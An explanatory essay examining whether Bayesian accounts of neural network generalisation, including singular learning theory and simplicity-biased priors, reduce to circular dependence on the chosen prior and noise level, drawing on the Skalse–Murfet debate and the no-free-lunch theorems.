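# Do Bayesian explanations of neural network generalisation depend too much on the chosen prior and noise level?

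## How a Bayesian account explains generalisation, and what has to be chosen

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Users care about generalisation error, the trained network's average loss on new data from the same source. Bayesian accounts of generalisation treat training as statistical inference. They start with a probability distribution over the weights, called the prior, update it on the training data, and explain good predictions by which weights the updated distribution makes probable. They must also assume how noisy the labels are, and critics object that the explanation comes entirely from the choice of prior and noise level.

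### The puzzle

How well a network fits its training data is weak evidence of how well it will do on new data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network with 1,649,402 weights fitted every training image and classified 85.75 per cent of the test images correctly, without any explicit measure to prevent overfitting. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same network in the same way. It again fitted every training image, but classified only 9.78 per cent of the test images correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

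Classical learning theory has difficulty explaining this. It bounds the gap between training error and test error using the capacity of the whole class of functions a learner can return, which is roughly the class's ability to fit arbitrary labels. A network that can fit random labels has so much capacity that the bound allows any test error. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a philosophical treatment of the debate, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) still regard the success of networks that fit their training data perfectly as unexplained by this theory.

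Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images. A network that fits the training set could label the test images in any of 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, ways. More than half of these labellings get between 47 and 53 of the test images wrong, and about 10<sup>−23</sup> per cent get three or fewer wrong. Yet networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averaged 1.88 per cent error on the test images. SGD, the standard training method, repeatedly shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of examples.

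So training is more likely to produce some of the functions that fit the data than others. Whatever causes this is called inductive bias, and a Bayesian account represents it with a prior.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior

Write $w$ for the weights, $f(x;w)$ for the network's output on input $x$, and $D$ for the training data, $n$ pairs of an input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$. The prior over weights, $p(w)$, is a probability distribution that the modeller places on the weights before seeing any data. A common choice is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\alpha^2$ for every weight. The likelihood, $p(D\mid w)$, is the probability that the model gives to the observed labels for fixed weights. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

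$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The denominator is the marginal likelihood, or evidence:

$$p(D)=\int p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) describes the marginal likelihood as the probability of generating the dataset from a model whose weights are drawn from the prior. It does not depend on the weights $w$, so it is irrelevant when comparing weight settings within a model, but it matters when comparing whole models.

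For a new input $x^*$ the Bayesian prediction averages over every weight setting, each counted by its posterior probability. This is the predictive distribution:

$$p(y^*\mid x^*,D)=\int p(y^*\mid x^*,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

Ordinary training keeps a single setting $\hat w$ and predicts with that.

### From a prior over weights to a prior over functions

Nobody has opinions about the 40,000th weight of a network. What bears on prediction is the distribution over input-output functions that results when weights come from $p(w)$, the prior over functions. To sample from it, draw a set of weights, run the network on the inputs of interest, and write down the outputs. When the outputs are class labels, the probability of a function $f$ is the share of the weight distribution that produces it:

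$$P(f)=\int \mathbb{1}[f_w=f]\;p(w)\,dw$$

Here $f_w$ is the function that the network computes with weights $w$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when that function is $f$ and 0 otherwise.

The architecture matters as much as $p(w)$ does, as two toy networks show. The first computes $f(x)=sx$ with a single weight $s$, and the second computes $f(x)=abx$ with two weights in successive layers. Both can express every straight line through the origin and nothing else. If each weight has a standard Gaussian prior, the slope falls between −0.1 and 0.1 with probability 8 per cent in the first network and 22 per cent in the second, because a product is small whenever either factor is small. The extra layer shifts the prior over functions towards flat lines, even though the available functions and the prior on each weight are the same.

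Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, say that the prior over weights has no meaning in isolation. They are right, but the choice of weight distribution can still cause problems. Fortuin (2021), in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, warns that the standard Gaussian, which many people use because it looks uninformative, concentrates the probability in a thin spherical shell. For a network with 1,649,402 weights, the length of the weight vector is almost certainly within a few units of 1,284.

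### The noise level and the temperature

In regression, where the labels are real numbers, the usual likelihood lets each label scatter around the network's output with a variance $\sigma^2$, the noise level:

$$p(y\mid x,w)=\mathcal N\big(y;\,f(x;w),\,\sigma^2\big)$$

$$-\log p(D\mid w)=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-f(x_i;w)\big)^2+\text{const}$$

The constant does not depend on $w$. Up to scale this is the squared-error loss, and $\sigma^2$ sets how much a miss costs. Missing a label by 1 costs 0.5 units of log-probability if $\sigma=1$ and 50 units if $\sigma=0.1$. Under a Gaussian prior the single most probable weight setting minimises

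$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-f(x_i;w)\big)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha^2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

which is ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. An engineer who tunes the strength of weight decay is therefore tuning the ratio of noise variance to prior variance, whether or not anyone involved thinks of it that way. The ratio fixes only the peak. How far the posterior spreads around the peak depends on both numbers.

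For classification into classes $1,\dots,K$ the network produces one score $f_k$ per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(y=k\mid x,w)=\frac{\exp f_k(x;w)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp f_j(x;w)}$$

The negative logarithm of this likelihood is the cross-entropy loss. There is no separate $\sigma^2$, and the size of the scores expresses how certain the label is. Mingard and colleagues use a stricter 0–1 likelihood, which equals 1 if the function reproduces every training label and 0 otherwise.

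Temperature is a further adjustment. Wilson and Izmailov write the tempered posterior as

$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto p(D\mid w)^{1/T}\,p(w)$$

With $T=1$ this is the ordinary posterior, and with $T<1$ it is a cold posterior, which concentrates more sharply on weights that fit the data. Fortuin raises the whole posterior, including the prior, to the power $1/T$. In Gaussian regression, the first version gives the same posterior over weights as replacing $\sigma^2$ with $T\sigma^2$, and Fortuin's version also replaces $\alpha^2$ with $T\alpha^2$. Temperature and noise level are therefore hardly separate choices in regression, although Wilson and Izmailov point out that changing the temperature and changing the noise level give different predicted variances for a new label. Later sections discuss experiments in which cold posteriors predicted better than the ordinary one.

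### Three functions and two priors

Suppose a modeller allows only three functions, $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$, and has two training points, (0, 0) and (1, 1). All three functions pass through both points, but at the test input $x=2$ they give 2, 4 and 8.

The functions fit the training data equally well, so they have the same likelihood at any noise level. The likelihood therefore cancels, and the posterior equals the prior. Suppose prior A gives the three functions probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and prior B gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The average prediction at $x=2$ is then 3.0 under A and 6.6 under B. The marginal likelihood of the training data is the same under both priors, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other either.

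Now let a third observation arrive, the label 4 at $x=2$, exactly on the curve $x^2$. The posterior then depends on the prior and on the noise level together:

| Prior | Noise $\sigma$ | Posterior of $x$ | Posterior of $x^2$ | Posterior of $x^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| B | 1 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| A | 2 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| B | 2 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 |

All four rows use the same data. With $\sigma=1$, both priors now lead to $x^2$ as the best guess. A modeller who starts from A and assumes $\sigma=2$ still considers the straight line about twice as probable as $x^2$, even after seeing a point that lies on the parabola.

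### Three kinds of Bayesian explanation

One kind of explanation uses the marginal likelihood. Wilson and Izmailov argue that generalisation depends on which datasets a model can produce and how it distributes probability among them. The probabilities must sum to one, so a model that spreads them over every possible labelling can give little to each. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filter all over an image, should therefore put more of its probability on realistic image labels than a large unstructured network does. Wilson and Izmailov also reproduced the random-label result without a neural network. They used a Gaussian process, a model that places its prior directly on functions. It fitted random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly but had a test accuracy of only 10.4 per cent, compared with 54.3 per cent when trained on the true labels. The (approximate) marginal likelihood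 fell as they corrupted more of the labels. This makes the random-label result less puzzling, but giving real labels a higher marginal likelihood than noise is an easy test to pass, and 54.3 per cent is far below the neural network's 85.75 per cent. A higher marginal likelihood also doesn't guarantee better predictions. In the toy example with $\sigma=1$, prior A has 1.4 times the marginal likelihood of prior B because the function it favours missed the data by less. Yet if the true function is $x^2$, prior B predicts better at $x=3$, giving 8.6 against prior A's 7.1, where the correct value is 9.

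A second kind of explanation is based on the prior over functions itself. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) claims that random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones. Under a 0–1 likelihood, the posterior of any function that fits the training data is $P(f)/P(D)$, where $P(D)$ is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit, so the relative probabilities of these functions are the same as under the prior. In the digit experiment, Mingard and colleagues estimated that this posterior falls roughly exponentially as the number of test errors rises, steeply enough to outweigh the vast number of functions that generalise badly. They also found that the functions with few errors were the simple ones, as measured by how many inputs lie close to a boundary between classes. This finding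 depends on the handwritten digits as much as on the networks, because a prior that favours simple functions helps only if the data source is simple in the same sense. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem establishes this link.

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, works with volumes of weight space. A model is singular when different weight settings can give the same function, so that the loss is flat in some directions around its minimum. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, give a compact version. Let $V(c)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $c$ of the minimum. As $c$ shrinks,

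$$V(c)\sim c^{\lambda}$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights. Take two weights and the loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$. The low-loss region is a disc with an area proportional to $c$, so $\lambda=1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$ and the second weight does nothing, the region is a strip with an area proportional to $\sqrt c$, and $\lambda=1/2$. Tightening $c$ by a factor of 100 shrinks the disc a hundredfold and the strip only tenfold. Regions with a small $\lambda$ therefore keep more of the prior's volume as the data demand a closer fit, and a theorem that a later section sets out ties $\lambda$ to the generalisation error of the Bayesian prediction.

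The modeller has four things to settle in each case, and they do different work:

| Choice | High marginal likelihood | Prior that favours simple functions | Singular learning theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Limits which datasets the model can produce, and how often | Sets how much of weight space each function occupies | Determines $\lambda$, jointly with the data source |
| Weight distribution | The average runs over it, so its width changes the evidence | Sets how often each function turns up in random draws | Must give positive density to the best weights |
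| Noise level | Enters every term of the average | Zero, under the 0–1 likelihood | Rescales the squared-error loss and leaves $\lambda$ alone |
| Temperature | Normally 1; any other value means a different likelihood | No effect under the 0–1 likelihood | Changes how heavily the data count and leaves $\lambda$ alone |

An entry of "zero" or "no effect" still hides a choice. A 0–1 likelihood assumes that every training label is correct, so one mislabelled image rules out every function that classifies it correctly. For their runs with squared-error loss, Mingard and colleagues switched to a Gaussian likelihood, whose variance must be chosen. In singular learning theory, the insensitivity is a property of $\lambda$, which describes the limit of a very small permitted loss. A real training set is finite, so it does not reach that limit.

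### A method for training and a theory of training

People use Bayesian methods for two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to build better predictors. A practitioner picks a prior and a likelihood, approximates the posterior by sampling or by fitting a simpler distribution to it, and averages the predictions. Dependence on the prior is then a practical matter, because the practitioner can try another value of $\alpha$ if one predicts badly on held-out data.

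The other purpose is to explain why networks trained by gradient descent, which does not compute a posterior, predict as well as they do. This needs the extra premise that gradient descent finds each function about as often as sampling from the posterior would. Mingard and colleagues made the premise testable by training the same network from many thousands of random starting points and counting how often each function appeared. Scherlis and Belrose state its most extreme form, that training draws samples from the Bayesian posterior. They think this is probably false for real networks, but they endorse weaker versions in which training favours regions of low loss in proportion to their prior volume. Nobody supposes that training literally searches at random, since Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of drawing a close equivalent of one small trained language model, Pythia 31M, from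 its starting distribution is about one in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup>.

If the posterior at $T=1$ predicts worse than plain gradient descent, a practitioner can lower the temperature. The result is a bigger problem for a theorist, because a posterior that predicts worse than the trained network is a poor explanation of why that network predicts well.

The initial weights are drawn from a distribution that the engineer specified, so that distribution is an obvious candidate for the prior and doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. Training does not supply a noise level in the same way. Dividing the squared-error loss by $2\sigma^2$ only rescales its gradient, and gradient descent follows exactly the same path if the step size is rescaled to compensate. The same training run is therefore compatible with any value of $\sigma^2$, but the posterior that is supposed to describe the run changes with $\sigma^2$.

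## The objection that the explanation is relative to the prior

The freedom to pick $\sigma^2$ after the fact is one case of a more general complaint about Bayesian explanations of generalisation. In steps, the complaint runs as follows:

1. Many functions fit a network's training data about equally well and disagree about new inputs.
2. The likelihood cannot separate these functions, so a Bayesian learner's preference among them comes from its prior over functions.
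3. A prior over functions that gives good predictions on one data source gives bad predictions on another.
4. Neither Bayes' rule nor the training data can establish that the prior suits the source at hand.
5. So a Bayesian account shows only that a network generalises well if its prior suits the source, which is what needed explaining.

The noise level enters at step 1, because it determines how closely a function must match the data to count as fitting it. Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute, and the example with $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$ illustrates them. The disagreement is over whether step 4 is true, and whether step 5 follows even if it is.

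The objection combines three charges that need different answers. The first is that the explanation is circular, because it assumes a prior that already suits the world, and predictions are good only under such a prior. The second is that the prior and noise level are arbitrary, because another reasonable choice of either would have given different predictions, and a theorist who knows the test results can pick the values that reproduce them. The third is a mismatch between the theorist's model, which has an exact posterior, and the network that the engineer trained, so even a correct account of the model might explain nothing about the network.

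Taking the prior from the distribution of initial weights avoids much of the arbitrariness, because the engineer fixed that distribution before seeing any test results. But it does not answer the charge of circularity, because the engineer could have trained the same network on data to which that prior is very poorly suited.

### Skalse's criticism of singular learning theory

Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) brought the circularity charge against singular learning theory, one Bayesian account of generalisation. According to the theory's theorems, weights with a low learning coefficient $\lambda$ come to dominate the posterior as data accumulate, and the error of the Bayesian prediction approaches its minimum at a rate of $\lambda/n$. Some popular expositions also claimed that a low $\lambda$ indicates a simple function, and that this simplicity explains the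 good predictions. Skalse denies that the mathematics shows that functions with a low $\lambda$ are simple. He argues that understanding how a learner generalises requires understanding its inductive bias. For a Bayesian learner, that bias comes from the prior over weights and from the parameter-function map, the rule that assigns a function to each weight setting. He thinks singular learning theory abstracts away from both.

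He calls the theory's result on generalisation "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand". On his reading, the result shows that the learner has good expected performance relative to its own implicit prior, which is reassuring only if that prior agrees with human beliefs about the problems the learner is likely to face.

Priors A and B from the three-function example show the effect he has in mind. The learner has seen (0, 0) and (1, 1) and must predict at $x=2$. Suppose someone draws the true function at random from one of the two priors. The expected squared error of the learner's average prediction is then:

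| Learner's prior | True function drawn from A | True function drawn from B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | 17.8 |
| B | 16.4 | 4.8 |

Each prior does well in a world that matches it and badly in the other one. A proof that learner A has the lowest expected error under prior A is correct, but it doesn't show which prior matches the real world.

The "sleight of hand" remark describes this kind of averaged result exactly. It describes Watanabe's theorem less well, because that theorem concerns one fixed data source and does not average sources over the prior. The result still depends on assumptions, through the value of $\lambda$, which depends on the source and the learner together, and through how much data is needed before $\lambda/n$ is a good approximation.

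Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected on similar grounds. He pointed out that the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is a function of the data source, the prior and the parameter map, so the theory does take into account what Skalse says it leaves out. Foré is right about the definition, and Skalse's own counterexample relies on it. But the theorem only relates $\lambda$ to error. Someone still has to show that $\lambda$ is small for a neural network trained on photographs, so Foré's objection doesn't answer that part of Skalse's complaint.

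### A polynomial learner with fifteen weights

The counterexample is a learner that fits polynomials of degree four, with a product of weights as each coefficient:

$$f(x)=\theta_1+\theta_2\theta_3\,x+\theta_4\theta_5\theta_6\,x^2+\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}\,x^3+\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}\,x^4$$

Skalse's example first used the single data point (0, 0), which he changed to (1, 1) after a comment by Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who works on singular learning theory. Both the constant function 1 and $x^4$ pass through the new point, and the constant is simpler. Skalse claims that $x^4$ has the lower learning coefficient, because more directions in weight space leave the function unchanged around $x^4$ than around the constant. If so, a Bayesian learner of this type would prefer the more complicated function, even though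 the learner satisfies every assumption of the theory.

Murfet said he was not sure, without more thought, which function had the lower coefficient. He did not pursue the question because he accepted that some learner would behave as Skalse wanted. A short calculation contradicts Skalse's claim about which function has the lower coefficient.

Suppose the training inputs take at least five distinct values, so that a low loss determines all five coefficients. The learner produces the constant 1 when $\theta_1=1$ and each of the four products contains at least one zero weight. Fixing one weight at zero in each product leaves 1, 2, 3 and 4 weights free, ten in all. The learner produces $x^4$ when $\theta_1=0$, each of the first three products contains at least one zero weight, and the last five weights multiply to 1. The first three products then leave 1, 2 and 3 weights free, and the last five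 weights have four free directions, so the total is again ten. In both cases the data constrain five directions out of fifteen, and $\lambda=5/2$.

A finer quantity, the multiplicity $m$, breaks the tie. The full formula for the volume of low-loss weights is

$$V(c)\sim c^{\lambda}\,\big(\log \tfrac1c\big)^{m-1}$$

and $m$ grows when several low-loss valleys cross, as they do where more than one weight in a product is zero. It comes to 11 for the constant, 10 for $x$, 9 for $x^2$, 8 for $x^3$ and 7 for $x^4$. A larger $m$ means more volume, so the theory favours the constant and puts $x^4$ last, the reverse of what Skalse claimed. If the learner sees only the point (1, 1), the loss constrains nothing except the sum of the coefficients. All five functions then lie in one fourteen-dimensional valley with $\lambda=1/2$ everywhere, and the learning coefficient cannot rank them at all.

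With one data point, the prior determines which function is preferred, and the strength of that preference can be estimated. If every weight has a standard Gaussian prior, all five coefficients are roughly forty times as likely to land within 0.1 of their targets for the constant function as for $x^4$. With a standard deviation of 3 for each weight, the ratio drops to about five. The prior favours the simpler function in both cases, but how strongly depends heavily on the standard deviation the modeller picked.

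Skalse's general point needs only a better example, and two weights are enough:

$$f(x)=a+(1-v^3)\,x^4$$

Here the constant 1 corresponds to $a=1$, $v=1$, and $x^4$ corresponds to $a=0$, $v=0$. The cube makes the function almost insensitive to $v$ near $v=0$, but not near $v=1$. With enough distinct inputs, the learning coefficient is 1 for the constant and 2/3 for $x^4$, so the theory now favours $x^4$. Under standard Gaussian weights, the probability of drawing a function within 0.1 of $x^4$ in both coefficients is about 36 times that of drawing one as close to the constant. Nobody would build this learner, but it satisfies the same mathematical assumptions as the others. A low learning coefficient therefore goes with simplicity only for some parameter-function maps.

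The people in the discussion largely agreed about this. Skalse had criticised the title of Carroll's exposition, *Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*. Carroll called the polynomial example pathological, and Skalse agreed, adding that a low $\lambda$ almost certainly does go with simplicity in neural networks. His objection was that this is an extra assumption about neural networks and does not follow from the theorems.

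### Possible generalisation and actual generalisation

Murfet answered Skalse by separating two questions. The first is how overparameterised models can generalise at all, when the usual formulas for trading fit against complexity penalise every weight. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well.

He thinks singular learning theory comes close to explaining how neural networks can generalise. It is still unclear whether the infinite-data limit is appropriate in practice, how the Bayesian error relates to the test error of a network trained by SGD, and whether some technical conditions hold. He conceded that the theory is far from explaining why neural networks in fact generalise. At the time, its specific results about networks consisted of results for an old type with one smooth activation function, some bounds for shallow networks, and results for deep linear networks,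 which only multiply matrices together. He wrote that researchers do not understand what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models, or what makes a dataset "natural".

Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. He does not find the possibility question very mysterious, since an ideal Bayesian would give some prior probability to every computable model, and the number of parameters is then no longer important. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about what to study next. Murfet thinks the theory reduces the hard question to the more definite one of why networks trained on natural data have a low achievable loss, a low $\lambda$ and a low value of a related quantity called the singular fluctuation. Skalse accepts that this reduction is non-trivial but expects more from studying the parameter-function map directly.

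Another participant sketched a possible way to close the gap. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons generated the data, and the learner has four. The learner can copy one neuron and split its output between the two copies in any proportion, or switch the spare neuron off and vary its remaining weights, without changing the function. This freedom lowers $\lambda$. It is absent if a four-neuron network generated the data. So a network learns more easily from data that a smaller network could have generated. Skalse asked whether this merely assumes that the network's inductive bias matches the world. The participant replied that it assumes instead that small networks match the world. Skalse answered that the two assumptions are equivalent once one adds that networks favour functions that small networks can express.

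That exchange considerably narrows the circularity charge. The claim that a learner with spare neurons favours functions of smaller networks is mathematical, so it can be proved or refuted without data. The further claim that the sources people care about resemble small networks is empirical. An account that separates these claims has one explicit, unproved premise about the world.

Skalse, a critic of singular learning theory, does not object to treating gradient descent as Bayesian, because he thinks it behaves similarly to Bayesian inference in experiments. Murfet, who defends the theory, considers the gap between them larger. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), a podcast interview, he called the relation between SGD and the posterior "very tricky" and did not expect anyone to settle it soon.

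Skalse's own complaint about mismatch is that the theorems assume unlimited data and a loss that varies smoothly with the weights. He imagines a landscape without that smoothness, where two valleys of low loss cross at a point. A random walk along the valleys visits the neighbourhood of the crossing more often than any other single place, but it spends most of its time elsewhere, so the crossing does not dominate. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises the further concern that, with finite data and very many weights, the error in the theory's approximation can grow exponentially with something like the number of weights. How quickly the limit becomes relevant as data increases is an empirical question, as Murfet also insists, and he reports that the theory has worked surprisingly well in small models.

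In the interview, the host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the variance of the initial weights changes how a deep linear network learns. With a large variance the weights hardly have to change, and with a very small one the network learns structure in stages. If the distribution of initial weights is the prior, the choice of prior matters, although it does not affect the theory's leading terms. Murfet had not studied the question, but he said that in his own small experiments the prior's contribution was "not insignificant" at the amounts of data he used.

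### Whether a prior-relative result can be tested

One commenter, who had worked on experiments with Nina Rimsky, agreed that the theory is relative to the learner's prior but denied that this was a defect. The commenter gave the example of light, which takes a locally fastest path through a medium. This principle is informative even though the path depends on the medium and need not be the simplest one. Predictions from singular learning theory likewise depend on the loss landscape, and experiments have sometimes confirmed them. Skalse answered that the result is non-trivial in that its proof is long, but that it provides little information about how actual networks behave.

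The light analogy works only if we can measure the medium independently. An optician measures the refractive index of glass and then predicts the light's path through it. If we could find the index only by watching the light bend, the law would predict much less. The equivalent for a network would be to measure $\lambda$, or the prior over functions, and then predict something not used in the measurement.

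Murfet describes a test of roughly this form in the AXRP interview. The test compares two similar solutions that a network could move to during training, one simpler with a slightly higher loss and the other more complex with a lower loss. From the two losses and the two learning coefficients, a theorist can work out which solution has the higher posterior probability, and then check which one SGD finds. Murfet reports that in a toy model, a small network that has to store more features than it has dimensions, SGD did seem to end up at the more probable solution. He said nobody knows whether this holds in general, and he was more cautious about solutions that lie far apart in weight space, where the path of training may matter more than the posterior. So the commenter is right that a prior-relative theory can make risky predictions. But the confirmed predictions in this exchange concern which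 solution a small network reaches, and Skalse was asking why large networks predict well on real data.

### No free lunch

Step 3 of the objection draws on the no-free-lunch theorems. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) set out several versions of these theorems and ask what they imply for the justification of learning algorithms.

Here is a simple version. Let $X$ be a finite set of inputs, and let $f^*$ assign the true label, 0 or 1, to each of them. A learning algorithm $A$ takes a labelled sample $S$ and returns a classifier $A(S)$. Write $L_{\bar S}(A(S))$ for the share of inputs outside the sample that this classifier gets wrong. Then for every algorithm $A$, and every choice of training inputs that leaves at least one input unseen,

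$$\mathbb{E}_{f^*\sim\,\mathcal U}\big[L_{\bar S}(A(S))\big]=\frac12$$

where $\mathcal U$ gives the same probability to all $2^{|X|}$ possible labellings.

The proof works by counting the possible labellings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald use the example of bowls of oatmeal with three yes-or-no features, which gives eight possible bowls, each tasty or not. If the algorithm has seen six of them, there are four ways to label the other two. Whatever the algorithm predicts, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two labellings, and neither right under the last, so its average error is one half. An algorithm that predicts the opposite of every pattern it has seen therefore does exactly as well on average as one that follows the patterns.

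The theorem's result depends entirely on the uniform distribution $\mathcal U$, which in Bayesian terms is a prior under which the probability of any unseen label stays at one half no matter how much data arrive. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with earlier critics that this amounts to assuming a universe in which learning is impossible. The theorem is therefore no evidence that algorithms are equally good in the actual world. The networks trained on handwritten digits had error rates far below the theorem's average of one half, so the true labels of digits are clearly not a typical draw from $\mathcal U$.

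David Wolpert, who proved early versions of the no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s, argued that anyone who uses an algorithm must show that the true distribution over learning problems favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must first justify the uniform distribution, and that it is unclear what a probability over all possible learning problems would mean. They keep a weaker theorem that does not average over learning problems. For every algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a learning problem on which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. In one textbook version, if the sample covers at most half the possible inputs, every algorithm has an expected error of at least a quarter on some problem that another algorithm solves without error.

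This weaker theorem is enough for the objection because it implies that no prior over functions can succeed on every source that some learner could master. The premise that a network's prior suits the data therefore cannot be proved by mathematics alone.

### Model-relative justification

The charge that Bayesian explanations are circular closely resembles David Hume's eighteenth-century problem of induction. Hume argued that neither logic nor experience can justify inferring the future from the past. Logic cannot, because the future could differ from the past without contradiction. Experience cannot, because an appeal to past success relies on the same inference. If a theorist says that networks generalise because the world is simple, and believes this because simple theories have worked so far, Hume's objection to arguing from experience applies.

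Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer by changing what counts as a learning algorithm. The no-free-lunch theorems concern functions that take only data and return a conclusion, but many standard methods also take a model, which contains the user's assumptions about the problem. Bayesian learning is the clearest case, because its output is undefined without a prior. They argue that it is unfair to demand that such a method work whatever the world is like, and that it should instead do as well as possible relative to the model it is given. Learning theorists can prove that some methods meet this standard and others fail it.

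The strength of the Bayesian guarantee depends on what the prior represents. If the prior states the user's actual beliefs, the Bayesian classifier has the smallest expected error according to those beliefs. If the user picked the prior for convenience, as most practitioners do, the guarantee is weaker. Suppose the true distribution of labels belongs to the model, the set of distributions to which the prior gives positive weight. Then, under mild conditions, some priors make the posterior concentrate around the true distribution at a known rate, and the error approaches the best achievable.

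Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not claim to have refuted Hume. The user's assumptions about a given problem need support, which rests on further assumptions, and the regress has no obvious end. They consider this more tolerable than a single vast assumption that nature is uniform, because it resembles how researchers defend particular inferences. This seems right, since a radiologist can give reasons why the position of a shadow in a scan should matter for its label without appealing to the uniformity of nature.

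### Does a justification explain the success?

A model-relative justification shows that a method was sensible given certain assumptions, but not why it worked. Similarly, a bet can win or lose whether or not it was sensible.

The guarantee for convenient priors assumes that the truth lies somewhere in the model. For a neural network that can fit random labels on tens of thousands of images, the model is so large that this assumption rules out almost nothing. Priors A and B in the three-function example both satisfy it, since they give positive weight to the same three functions, yet they lead to very different predictions at $x=2$. The guarantee also concerns what happens as data accumulate, while the puzzle is why networks do well with the data they have, and there the relative sizes of the prior probabilities matter. Nobody states those probabilities when building a network, so they do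 not record anyone's beliefs about the problem.

An explanation of successful generalisation therefore needs the premise that the prior over functions suits the source of the data. It doesn't follow that the explanation is circular. Explaining why a key opens a lock requires describing both the key and the lock, and the explanation is no worse for applying only to locks of that shape. It would be empty, though, if all we knew about the key was that it opens this lock. Similarly, "the network generalised because its prior suited the data" is empty if the good test results are the only evidence that the prior suited the data.

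Every rival account also needs a premise of this kind. Classical learning theory comes closest to avoiding one, because some of its guarantees hold for any data source. Skalse cites the guarantee that a learner that minimises its training error over a class of functions will, with high probability, come within $\varepsilon$ of the best function in the class if it has on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Here $d$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. But the guarantee only compares the learner with the best function in the class, and how good that function is depends on the data source. The guarantee also requires a lot of data. If a network can label 50,000 images in every possible way, coming within 5 percentage points of the best function calls for something like 20 million examples. PAC-Bayes bounds, which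 a later section discusses, hold without assuming that the prior is true, but they are small only when the prior happens to favour functions that fit the data.

Skalse's preferred explanation, that random weights are biased towards simple functions, has the same structure. To get from that bias to good predictions, he assumes that real problems tend to have simple solutions, and he says nobody can prove this assumption about the world mathematically. If needing such a premise defeats singular learning theory, it also defeats his account. His stronger argument is that singular learning theory gives too little detail about which functions networks prefer, but further work could in principle supply that detail.

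The circularity charge refutes the claim that a Bayesian account shows why networks would generalise whatever the data were like, a claim no such account could support. Against a more modest account, the charge is a demand for independent evidence. A theorist could seek that evidence by fixing the prior before seeing any test results and using it to predict failures as well as successes. For example, suppose we shuffle the pixels of every image in the same way. A fully connected network, with its first-layer weights drawn independently from one distribution, has the same prior over functions before and after the shuffle, so on a Bayesian account its accuracy should not change on average. A convolutional network should get worse, because its small filters rely on neighbouring pixels belonging together. These predictions could turn out wrong, and making them requires knowing which functions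 random weights produce.

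## How the distribution over weights fixes the distribution over functions

If the distribution of initial weights serves as the prior, researchers don't have to invent a prior over functions. They can measure that prior by drawing weights many times and counting how often each function appears.

### Counting functions

Counting works only if the same function turns up more than once, so the experimenters need a small set of possible inputs. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis used Boolean functions that take seven zeros or ones and return a single zero or one. There are 128 possible inputs, and therefore 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, functions. Their network had two hidden layers of 40 neurons with the ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative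 ones with zero.

They drew the weights up to ten billion times and ranked the functions by how often each one appeared. The function at rank $r$ had a probability close to $1/(r\ln 2^{128})$. On this curve the most common function accounts for about 1.1 per cent of all draws, whereas a uniform prior would give every function a probability of 3 × 10<sup>−39</sup>. They extrapolated the curve to estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, because ten billion draws cannot measure probabilities below about one in ten billion.

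Replacing Gaussian weights with uniform ones, or changing their variance, had very little effect on the curve. This stability is partly a matter of arithmetic. In a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to each neuron's input), multiplying all the weights by the same positive number only multiplies the output by a positive number. The sign of the output decides the label, so every label stays the same. With bias terms, this argument is only approximate.

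The argument applies only to labels. In a ReLU network with ten hidden layers, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048. In regression with a fixed noise level, this scaling would drastically change the prior.

### How complexity limits probability

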